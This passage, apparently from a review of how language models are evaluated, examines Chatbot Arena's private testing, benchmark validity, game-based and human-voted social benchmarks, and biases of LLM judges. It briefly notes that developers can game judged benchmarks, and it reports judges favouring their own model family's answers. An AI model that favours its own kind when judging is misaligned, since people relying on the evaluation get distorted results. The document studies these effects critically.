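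This inflates ratings even if the versions are equally good. Each measured rating is partly luck, and the highest of several lucky or unlucky numbers is on average higher than any one of them:

E[max(β₁, …, β_N)] > E[β_k]

where β_k is the measured rating of version k. Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models were ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage from private testing, but their paper is inconsistent about its size. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

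Arena's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. They also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the ratings gave no evidence of a real difference. They said that their testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the system had room for. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

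An earlier, shorter reply on social media disappointed the programmer Simon Willison because it did not address companies picking their best result and hiding the rest. The longer reply gives a figure for the advantage companies gain this way, but also defends the practice, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if votes are the right standard, but if voters reward something other than quality, private testing helps companies find the version with the most of that other trait.

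Private testing probably matters little for WildBench's original check. An 11-point gain corresponds to winning 51.6% of battles instead of 50%. If one model had gained that much, the order of the six would not have changed, because neighbouring models were between 14 and 29 points apart. Private testing matters more at the top of today's leaderboard, where the leading models can be two points apart. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing a few votes can change which models come first, both on this leaderboard and on ones for images, web design and search.

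Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They presented this as evidence that companies with more Arena data have an advantage on Arena. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so a gain there doesn't demonstrate a gain in human votes. Yet Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena. LMArena's objection seems fair. If it is right, researchers can't treat a change on one leaderboard as a change on another, even when the two are very highly correlated.

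Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters' comparisons stayed stable while their standards rose. The rise was similar across models and also appeared within the same voter over time. Correcting each model's results with the trend from other models' battles reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. Stable comparisons make Arena's ratings fairly reliable, but they don't show whether voters prefer answers for the reasons a researcher has in mind.

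### Fifty-six benchmarks and their judges

Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning on a much larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. WildBench is not among the 56, though the similarly named safety benchmark WildGuard is. To save computing time, the researchers excluded benchmarks with multi-turn tasks, which rules out Sotopia.

The researchers first labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured. Seventeen covered four capability concepts: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. Each model then answered up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. The researchers dropped four benchmarks because the best models barely beat the median one. They dropped four more because the scores depended on the format of the answer. One of these,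 bAbI, asked for a single word, but 52 of its questions had two-word answers such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero, so those scores reflected a badly worded instruction.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues asked whether two that shared a concept ranked the models more similarly than two that didn't. They also looked at single questions on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. Here they used a standard formula from educational testing:

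P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is a model's ability and b is a question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. If separate abilities predict no better, the two benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

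The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with each other but also with knowledge benchmarks. Only the summarization benchmarks ranked models differently from the rest. Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often disagreed. The researchers don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover several different things.

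One clear success for the method was over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but assuming separate abilities predicted the answers much better than assuming a shared one. Over-refusal benchmarks were designed to capture this separation, so the result suggests that the method can detect a real distinction.

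It also identified some doubtful labels. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, asks, for example, whether Maria or John is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may fail this question because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. More generally, two scores from the same bias benchmark, one for gender and one for race, resembled each other more than two scores for gender from different benchmarks.

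In the result most relevant to WildBench, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. With three formats (multiple choice, exact matching of short answers, and LLM judging), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only LLM judging from everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058, which is no evidence of a positive effect.

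However, the test is seriously weakened because every judge-scored benchmark in it measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format. This makes it hard to separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of measuring refusal. The two-way version also treats reasoning and comprehension as sharing a format, and the study had already found that capability benchmarks rank models alike. Much of the apparent effect of judging could therefore be a difference between refusal and capability. The one exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark that grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the judge-scored refusal tests. This points towards a real format effect, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark.

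The finding held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and it didn't change when the researchers replaced the judge on four benchmarks. The benchmarks also didn't all use the same judge, since several used a model trained specially for the purpose. Old models or one odd judge are therefore unlikely to explain the finding. However, these checks don't show whether it comes from using a judge or from the concept being measured, because all the judge-scored benchmarks measured refusal. A better test would score answers to both reasoning and refusal questions in several ways.

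WildBench's agreement with Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval is weak evidence that the three measure the same ability, because all of them use LLM judges. Their agreement with Arena is stronger evidence because Arena's ratings come from people. A bias found only in LLM judges can't explain that correlation, although a preference that LLM judges and people share still could.

### When competent raters disagree

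The previous section's argument for LLM judges treated disagreement between raters as carelessness. For some tasks, there may be no single answer that careful people would agree on. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a poetic G20 essay and 40% prefer a plainer one with more data, and none of them makes a mistake. Two randomly chosen readers agree

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

or 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the poetic essay agrees with a random reader 60% of the time. It seems to beat the human raters, although it has only sided with the majority and is wrong for everyone else. A judge that corrected people's careless errors would produce exactly the same figures. Asking the same readers again some weeks later would help to tell the two cases apart, since careless choices should change more often than settled preferences.

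There is some evidence of such differences on Arena. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses about 136,000 votes from 2025 to compare visitors who wrote in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. For some pairs of models, the language groups disagreed about which model they preferred. Their tastes may differ, or one model may simply write better Polish. Either way, a single rating hides the difference, and a Polish speaker who picks the higher-rated model may get the worse one. WildBench can't detect this because it uses only English requests.

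Experts also disagree with each other. When Diddee and colleagues asked ten language researchers to judge whether test questions were relevant to a stated use, the researchers' chance-corrected agreement was between 0.10 and 0.29, depending on the kind of use. Most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", so the researchers seemed to have different thresholds rather than opposite views. Sotopia's low agreement on relationships and believability may have a similar cause. For example, two raters may reasonably disagree about whether a friendship survives when one friend refuses the other a blanket.

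*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, shows how judges can hide this variety. Three people and three LLM judges assessed legal reasoning produced under three set-ups, and all six ranked the set-ups in the same order. On individual scores, though, the judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, and their scores followed a different pattern from the human consensus. A researcher who saw only the judges' scores would think the cases were clearer than they were. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds that the usual checks measure whether judges reproduce human scores but reveal less about whether judges and people find the same cases difficult.

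### Predicting preferences without defining an ability

Supporters of WildBench can reply that a company choosing a chatbot wants to know which one its users will prefer, and a score that predicts this is useful even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Lenders similarly use credit scores to predict repayment without settling what makes a person trustworthy. Lin and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that WildBench and Arena share the goal of evaluating models on difficult tasks from real users.

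This is a good reply for WildBench, but it supports only claims about what users like, not claims about whether the answers are accurate or good for users. A prediction also needs regular checking against new votes, because without knowing why it works, nobody can say in advance when it will fail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' result for Arena-Hard suggests that a benchmark can match Arena closely in one year and only loosely two years later.

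The reply is weaker for Sotopia, because its judge predicts the scores trained raters would give after reading a transcript, and few people need to know those scores for their own sake. To defend the overall score as a prediction, researchers would have to link it to outcomes outside the benchmark, such as whether people who negotiate with a high-scoring model are satisfied with the deal a week later or would negotiate with it again.

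## The case for scoring by game rules or human votes

The rules of a game determine who wins, so no rater has to interpret the result. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had language models play 22 social games and counted who won. Zhou and Sap also worked on Sotopia, and SOCIALGYM extends Sotopia's code from two characters to several. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept open-ended social scenes but paid trained people to vote on the replies. Neither team uses an LLM judge for its main ranking, but both tested such judges separately, with very different results.

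### A game of Werewolves

SocialGym's games range from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, to Survivor, in which six players talk and vote one another out. In six of the games, including Werewolves, some players have hidden roles. Werewolves has two werewolves, who know each other, and four villagers, who don't know anyone else's role. At night the werewolves secretly choose a victim. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's identity each night, and another, the Witch, has potions. By day the surviving players talk and then vote on whom to remove.

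The villagers win when both werewolves are out. The werewolves win as soon as they equal or outnumber the villagers. If the werewolves kill a villager on the first night and the village then votes out another by mistake, two werewolves and two villagers remain, so the werewolves win.

He and colleagues tested whether discussion matters by replaying 270 games without it. The werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it. In a third version, each player reasoned privately instead of giving a speech, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won only 22%. Their advantage therefore came from what the players told one another, not from thinking before voting.

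### From results to ratings

Ten models played 4,588 games. The strongest were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, both far behind the best models of late 2026. The smallest was Qwen3-1.7B. Every model played every role in every game against the other nine, which evens out the effect of strong and weak partners.

In team games, one model plays a whole team, and the program compares each player with everyone on the other side. A Werewolves game, with two players against four, therefore produces eight comparisons. In the remaining games, the player with the higher score wins each comparison, and a tie counts as half a win for each player. He et al. fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses, to the comparisons from the 18 competitive games. With the average set at 1000, GPT-5-mini was rated 1122 and Qwen3-1.7B 922, a gap that corresponds to a predicted win rate of 76% for GPT-5-mini.

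The eight comparisons from any one Werewolves game all have the same result, but the published margins of error are calculated as if they were independent, so the margins are probably too narrow. The ranking looks stable, though, because ratings from a random fifth of the games ordered the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

An exact game result can still measure skill poorly. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games, including Insider. In Insider, a group tries to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one player who already knows the word steers the others and tries not to stand out. Qwen3-1.7B's players asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to say the word, which revealed who the Insider was. In games where someone found the word, they caught the Insider 76% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini, whose players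 found the word together, so a correct guess didn't identify the Insider.

The overall rating also depends on the choice of games. The ranking from hidden-role games alone correlates at 0.96 with the overall ranking, partly because those games make up 43% of the total. The ranking from the two competitive economic games correlates at 0.04. Two games are too few for a precise ranking, but He and colleagues found that noise couldn't explain a difference this large.

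### The judge and the final result

To compare the games with Sotopia's scoring, He and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B read every full transcript and rate each player on the seven dimensions of Sotopia-Eval. They then took all 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results. They counted an agreement when the player with the better result also had the higher average score, and half an agreement when the two players' average scores were tied.

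| Judge's score | Agreement with results, by pair | Rank correlation with ratings, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven dimensions | 92.5% | 0.98 |
| Average without the goal score | 81.0% | 0.95 |

Random choices would agree with the results 50% of the time. But the transcripts included the results, so the judge could read who had won and give that player a high goal score without understanding why they had won.

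The 92.5% is suspiciously high for a judgement of skill, because these games involve luck. When He and colleagues replayed games of Survivor with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed 73% of the time, so a judge who graded only the quality of play should sometimes rate a loser above the winner. The figure shows that the judge could find a result in a long transcript and reflect it in a score, which is useful but much easier than recognising good play.

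The 81.0% is harder to dismiss because it leaves out the dimension that winning affects most directly, but knowing who won may still have affected the other six ratings. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes this as outcome bias, judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. For example, a judge may rate the same accusation by a villager as shrewd or reckless depending on whether it has been told that the village won or lost.

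The judge's general impression may also affect all its ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect, but people are prone to this too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters on either set of essays. Replacing the judge with people who read the same endings might therefore not solve the problem.

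Telling the judge to ignore the result may not work either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see information about earlier evaluations. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the anchoring effect in the one numerical case where the researchers tried them. A better test for SocialGym would stop each transcript early, for example after the first day's discussion in Werewolves, and ask the judge who had played better so far.

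The correlations across models are also weaker evidence of the judge's insight than they seem. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so even a judge with little insight into the games could rank these ten models fairly well. ToMBench, a multiple-choice test about what people in stories know and believe, involves no games, yet it has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the overall ratings.

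### Secrets that a program can find

Rules can also measure particular behaviours during a game. Keeping secrets is a good candidate, because GPT-4's secret scores in Sotopia had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's scores. In Chameleon, four of the five players know a secret word. Each gives a clue to show the others that they know it, while trying not to reveal it to the fifth player, the Chameleon. A program can search the four players' messages for the word.

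GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but GPT-5-mini named it in the later discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four pointed to rugby. A Chameleon who has been caught can still guess the word. It succeeded in 63% of games in which someone had named the word in the discussion, and in 15% of games in which nobody had. The rules listed the Chameleon among those taking part in the discussion, but the instructions didn't include a warning that it could read the other players' messages.

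How well models kept the word out of their clues had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their results on PrivacyLens, a test of whether models recognise when sharing private information is inappropriate. Its correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were no higher than 0.51. Critics of LLM judges want scores to correlate more strongly with a related ability than with other abilities, as they did here. But with only ten models, the approximate 95% intervals run from 0.25 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.76 and from −0.18 to 0.86 for one of 0.51, so the difference could be chance.

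The search works because the secret is a single word. Sotopia's police officer, Sasha Ramirez, could reveal what she did for her brother in many ways, so no list of phrases would catch them all.

### What winning leaves out

In SocialGym's version of bargaining, the rule for winning can reward behaviour that most people would call unreasonable. Two players take turns proposing how to split 10 tokens, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything in that round. The player with more tokens after ten rounds wins. If the offer is 4 tokens, refusing is better for the responder's rating, because accepting would give the proposer 6 tokens, 2 more than the responder.

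GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. A buyer and seller who both followed GPT-4o's approach would reject many deals that would have left both better off.

For the four games of cooperation and coordination, which don't count towards the overall rating, He and colleagues report only how often a model scored higher than another player. If all four players in Stag Hunt cooperate perfectly and get the same reward, none of them records a win. Gemma3-4B's 0% in that game therefore doesn't show whether it cooperated well or badly.

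In these games, lying carries no penalty beyond its effect on the result. The judge's scores for social rules were 0 almost everywhere, because deception is a legitimate part of play. He et al. acknowledge that resolving a disagreement or building trust over time often has no clear winner.

*SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Sotopia's, scores goal achievement and interpersonal skills separately, without a judge. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories, including one in which a schoolboy tries to escape a gang of bullies. The model plays the main character and chooses between prepared lines, usually two, at each turning point. The writers marked in advance which endings achieve the character's goal. Separate multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognise a line that uses a particular skill, such as persuasion.

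In Chinese, the best model achieved its goals 47% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for people. Where models failed and people succeeded, the models had often chosen friendlier lines. A score based on endings counts those choices as mistakes, even if someone might prefer a model that chooses the friendlier lines.

Prepared lines also limit what a model can do. When five models wrote their own next line, the line resembled a prepared one 67% of the time in Chinese and 60% in English. In the remaining cases, the story had no branch for what the model wrote.

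### Trained raters and single replies

Each of SocialArena's 5,702 scenes stops partway through a conversation, and two models each write the next reply. In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex left to start a company, which has just raised money. Jamie stayed, has worked three weekends in a row and was recently answering emails at 2 a.m. Each model first writes out what Alex thinks both characters feel and want, then replies as Alex in one to three sentences.

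A rater then chooses one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, both are good or both are poor. At least three raters judge each pair of replies, and the majority decides. Wang and colleagues discard the pair if all three disagree. Raters also vote on how well each model understood the characters' emotions, beliefs and other mental states, and they must give concrete reasons.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote by any standard they like, whereas SocialArena's raters first studied written guidelines and worked examples. The guidelines favour empathy but include exceptions. A reply shouldn't make a concession that solves today's problem and causes a worse one later, or comfort someone who has cheated or stolen. A traumatised character shouldn't recover after one kind sentence. Experts checked some of every rater's work in each batch, and if less than 75% of the checked work passed, the team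 removed that rater's votes from the batch and gave the rater more training. This process defines a good reply more clearly, but other people may not share the researchers' definition.

The raters still disagreed often. All three gave the same verdict on 39.2% of pairs, and exactly two agreed on 52.5%. The chance that two randomly chosen raters of the same pair agreed is therefore

0.392 + 0.525 / 3 = 0.57

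or 57%, compared with 25% if they had chosen among the four verdicts at random.

The resulting leaderboard covers 15 models, with GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 in the top three. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but raters didn't see which model had written which reply. The rankings varied between kinds of scene, such as friendship and conflict, so one overall rating is an unreliable guide to choosing a model for a specific purpose.

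### LLM judges on the same replies

To test LLM judges, Wang and colleagues had three experts agree on verdicts for 152 pairs of replies. Four models then judged each pair and gave their reasons, as did a trained rater chosen at random for that pair.

| Judge | Verdicts that matched the experts' | Reasons that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human rater | 127 of 152 (84%) | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68 of 152 (45%) | 16% |
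| Kimi K2.5 | 68 of 152 (45%) | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 of 152 (44%) | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 65 of 152 (43%) | 25% |

Choosing at random among the four options would score 25%, or 38 correct verdicts. In the full set of votes, though, B won 44% of the time and A 39%. If the test has the same mix, always answering "B" would score about 44%, as well as the LLM judges did. With so few pairs, the differences between the four models are not meaningful, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between them and the human raters is far too large to be chance.

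Part of that gap may come from the instructions. The judging prompt in the paper includes criteria for empathy, believable changes of emotion and not comforting wrongdoers. It omits the raters' rules about long-term interests and invented facts, as well as their worked examples, so the models were given much less of the experts' standard than the human raters had learned.

Ties may matter too. A judge that calls two decent replies "both good" is wrong whenever the experts preferred one, even slightly. Wang and colleagues report only total accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors were such ties and how many were votes for the worse reply.

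*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found much better results for LLM judges. It compared how models, experts and crowdworkers rated separate aspects of empathic conversations. The models were generally reliable on the same aspects as the experts, and much more reliable than the crowdworkers. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour. SocialArena instead uses a single verdict to cover everything that makes a reply fitting, so its result doesn't establish a general limit on LLM judges.

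### Why both results can hold

The judge in SocialGym often only had to identify who won. If the transcript ends with both werewolves out of the game, every villager should get a high goal score. In SocialArena, the judge can't read the right reply off the scene. Suppose one reply has Alex offer Jamie a job and the other has Alex ask how Jamie is coping. The offer could solve Jamie's problem or humiliate him in front of a more successful friend. To choose between the replies, the judge has to predict how Jamie would feel, and it may do this badly even if it is excellent at extracting results from transcripts.

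Scoring Sotopia requires both abilities. A judge can find the chair's price in the transcript, but deciding whether the bargaining damaged the relationship between two neighbours is much more like answering a SocialArena question. Zhou and colleagues' 2023 comparison fits this explanation, since GPT-4's scores matched human ratings more closely on goals than on relationships or believability. Neither of the newer studies tests the explanation directly, because the two differed in their judges as well as their tasks.

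### The price of each method

SocialGym's tournament cost about $170 in fees for the three OpenAI models. That figure excludes the cost of running the other seven models and the judge on the researchers' own hardware. Anyone with similar hardware can rerun the games cheaply after changing a model, although a tournament of the most expensive current models would cost more.

SocialArena's 17,676 votes cost $132,400, or about $7.50 each, including recruiting and training the raters. Adding a sixteenth model would take 15 new pairings. With 50 to 80 scenes per pairing and three votes per scene, that is 2,250 to 3,600 votes, or roughly $17,000 to $27,000 at the same average price. A team could hardly afford to compare several versions of a model this way during training.

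Cost also explains why SocialArena judges single replies rather than longer conversations, which are more expensive to rate. Raters often comment on whether a reply would repair a relationship or settle a matter, but they have to predict this from a few sentences. Longer conversations would show more of what happened. Wang and colleagues plan a public website where people can post their own social dilemmas and vote on the answers. That would make votes much cheaper, but the voters would not have the training that SocialArena's raters had.

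## Do judges reward length, style or answers like their own?

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from related models. In recent tests, strong judges were mostly much less affected by position than weak ones, but they were not consistently less drawn to longer answers or to those of related models. Human voters share some of these preferences, so not all of this counts as bias. If people pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time and a judge picks it 65% of the time, the judge's bias relative to people is five percentage points. Someone predicting which chatbot people will like has no reason to remove the shared preferences, but these are also a problem for someone who wants to know which answer is more accurate.

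Researchers test for four effects in different ways:

| Effect | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Length | Compare how often the judge and people pick the longer answer from the same pairs |
| Formatting and tone | Change an answer's style but not its content, and see whether the verdict changes |
| Order | Show the judge the same pair again with the answers swapped |
| Own family | Compare the judge's verdicts on a related model's answers with those of unrelated judges |

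### Length

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, and 12 LLM judges compared the same pairs. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. Measured as the excess over 50%, the annotators therefore shared about two-thirds of the judges' preference for longer answers.

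The remaining 4.7 points varied a lot between judges. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, compared with 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For overall quality, judges showed no excess preference for the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but an excess of 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. When annotators saw a tie but the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

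Only one annotator labelled each pair behind these figures, so nobody knows how often another person would have chosen differently. Longer answers also tend to contain more, so a judge may be rewarding extra content that the annotator didn't value.

### Does length explain WildBench's ranking?

On WildBench, the average length of a model's answers correlates with its Arena rating at 0.47 for the top six models and 0.55 for all 14. Arena ratings come from human votes, so these figures don't measure the judge's bias. Voters may like long answers, or better models may write more. Either way, a judge that ignored length might match the voters less closely.

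Lin and colleagues call WildBench robust to length bias and give examples. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B wrote answers of almost the same average length (2,965 and 2,983 characters) but ranked 33rd and 5th among 40 models. Yi-1.5-6B wrote the fourth-longest answers but ranked 29th.

These examples show that length doesn't decide the ranking by itself, but it could still affect the scores. If the judge gave a bonus for every extra hundred characters, the two Llamas would receive almost the same bonus and remain far apart. Yi-1.5-6B might have ranked even lower without the bonus. To detect a bonus, researchers need answers of similar quality but different length, or human verdicts to compare with the judge's.

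Comparing GPT-3.5 with Llama-2-70B comes closer to such a test. On hard prompts, Arena's voters rated GPT-3.5 higher by 35 points, but WildBench's judge slightly preferred Llama-2-70B when it compared their answers directly. On the September 2024 leaderboard, GPT-3.5's answers averaged 1,844 characters and Llama-2-70B's averaged 3,138. This is consistent with the judge favoring length more than people do, but the voters and the judge saw different prompts, and one pair of models can't rule out other explanations.

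### Does the length margin work?

WildBench counts a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. Across all 14 models, this length margin raises the Pearson correlation with Arena only from 0.973 to 0.976. For the top six models, it raises the correlation from 0.974 to 0.992 when GPT-4-Turbo is the only opponent, but lowers it from 0.985 to 0.973 when Claude 3 Haiku is. Lin and colleagues conclude that the margin is effective, but differences this small and inconsistent are weak evidence for that.

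The correlation is also a poor test, because a length correction can change individual models' ranks a lot while barely changing the correlation. On the September leaderboard, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with SimPO wrote the longest answers, averaging 4,277 characters. It ranked 14th by WB-Elo without a length correction and 21st with one. GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote long answers, fell from 12th to 18th. These drops don't show whether the models' original scores were too high.

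The margin may also correct the wrong verdicts. If one answer has 3,000 characters and another has 3,600, the margin cancels a slight win for the longer one, although Mikhailov and colleagues found no excess preference for length at differences below 25%. If the longer answer has 6,500 characters and the judge calls it much better, the margin leaves the verdict unchanged, although they found the largest excess in pairs like this. They used different judges and tasks, so people would have to judge a sample of WildBench's pairs to check whether the same holds there.

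### Length control by regression

AlpacaEval corrects for length after the judging is finished. It fits a regression to a model's wins and losses with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. In simplified form:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + φd)))

Here θ is the model's advantage apart from length, d is how much longer its answer is than its opponent's, and φ is the strength of the length effect. If θ is 0.2, φ is 0.6 and the model's answers are always one unit longer, the model wins 69% of the time. Setting d to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

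The regression estimates the effect of length from the data and covers all wins, whereas WildBench's margin uses a fixed cut-off and covers only slight ones. But the regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If an essay on the G20 summit wins because it includes more of the requested trade data, the regression may count part of that win as a length effect.

Three models from WildBench's comparison show how it can help and hurt:

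| Model | Arena rating | AlpacaEval, plain win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1232 | 29.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1213 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1143 | 26.5 | 36.6 |

The plain win rate puts Llama-3-70B above Claude 3 Opus, while Arena ranks them the other way round. Length control corrects that but also puts Qwen1.5-72B above Llama-3-70B, though Arena voters rated Llama 70 points higher. Length control raises the Pearson correlation with Arena for the top six models from 0.865 to 0.892, but lowers the Spearman correlation for all 14 models from 0.960 to 0.924. On these models, neither way of correcting for length is clearly better than no correction.

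Length still affects comparisons between newer models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that three judges all ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on AlpacaEval by plain win rate, though Opus's answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari kept only prompts on which a model's answer was about as long as the baseline's, two of the judges preferred Opus. Length does not explain every surprising result, however. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers than the larger Qwen3-235B but stayed ahead of it under both of the paper's length adjustments.

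### Formatting and tone

There is less evidence about formatting and tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident tone, even in wrong answers, as a known bias of LLM judges, but doesn't estimate its size. People who vote on Arena without checking the facts may also prefer the more confident answer.

Style is hard to isolate because it tends to change along with other qualities of an answer. An answer with headings and bullet points may also be longer and better organised, and a reader may have good reason to value the organisation. A fair test would show people and model judges the same answer in several styles. If both changed their verdicts by the same amount, the effect would reflect a shared preference. WildBench's length margin and AlpacaEval's length control don't directly correct for tone or layout.

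Developers can game a judged benchmark by fitting their models to the judge's preferences instead of making the answers better.

### Order

The order effect is the easiest to measure, because a judge should give the same verdict when two answers swap places. The judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study kept 64.8% of their verdicts on average after the swap. In 15.0% of cases they chose whichever answer was shown first in both orders, and in 4.2% whichever was shown second. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts and GPT-5 83.2%, while the small Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1%. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer.

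A judge has no good reason to prefer an answer because it comes first, even if people do this too. Researchers can cancel this bias in the average score by judging every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. But judging both orders doesn't reveal which answer is better when the verdict changes with the order.

The two rewards for each pair of WildBench's baseline models provide an indirect check on whether the order of the answers affects the judge. If the judge always saw the tested model's answer in the same position and favoured that position, the mismatches between the two rewards would have the same sign for all three pairs. They are −1.6, +1.5 and −2.2 points, so order had little effect on these averages, either because the judge wasn't sensitive to it or because the positions varied and the effect cancelled out.

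Sotopia's judge doesn't compare rival outputs, so this kind of order effect can't arise there.

### Answers from the judge's own family

Mikhailov and colleagues also looked at 12 combinations of a judge and a related model. In nine, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest preference was GPT-5's for answers from an early version of GPT-4. Family membership doesn't fully explain these results, because GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own.

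To get these figures, the researchers took the judge's excess preference over the human labels and subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. The result can be positive even when the judge matches human preferences. Suppose people choose the GPT-4 answer in 60% of pairs, a GPT judge also does so in 60%, and unrelated judges do so in 50%. The measure gives (60 − 60) − (50 − 60) = 10 points of self-preference, because the unrelated judges choose GPT-4 less often than people do.

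Other recent studies disagree about how general the effect is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own, even judges whose answers were among the weakest. Answer quality, position and knowing which model wrote an answer did not explain this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the effect even when judges applied objective criteria, and it was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in other formats. That makes WB-Reward more exposed to it than WB-Score.

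By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when judges followed a rubric. Judges running on 5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Judges running on Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Both scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, Luna by the larger margin. Judges did not reward longer answers either. The study tested only one model per family, so its result may not apply to other models. It may also not apply to WildBench, whose checklists leave the judge more freedom than a strict rubric does.

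### GPT-4 in Sotopia and WildBench

GPT-4 wrote most of Sotopia's tasks, played characters in them and graded the conversations, but a comparison with Zhou and colleagues' human raters gives no sign that it favoured itself in the grading. GPT-4's goal scores exceeded the raters' by only 0.32 points for its own play, compared with 1.26 for GPT-3.5's and 1.11 for Llama-2's. The raters gave GPT-4 an average of 7.30 out of 10, so the scale left room for a much larger gap.

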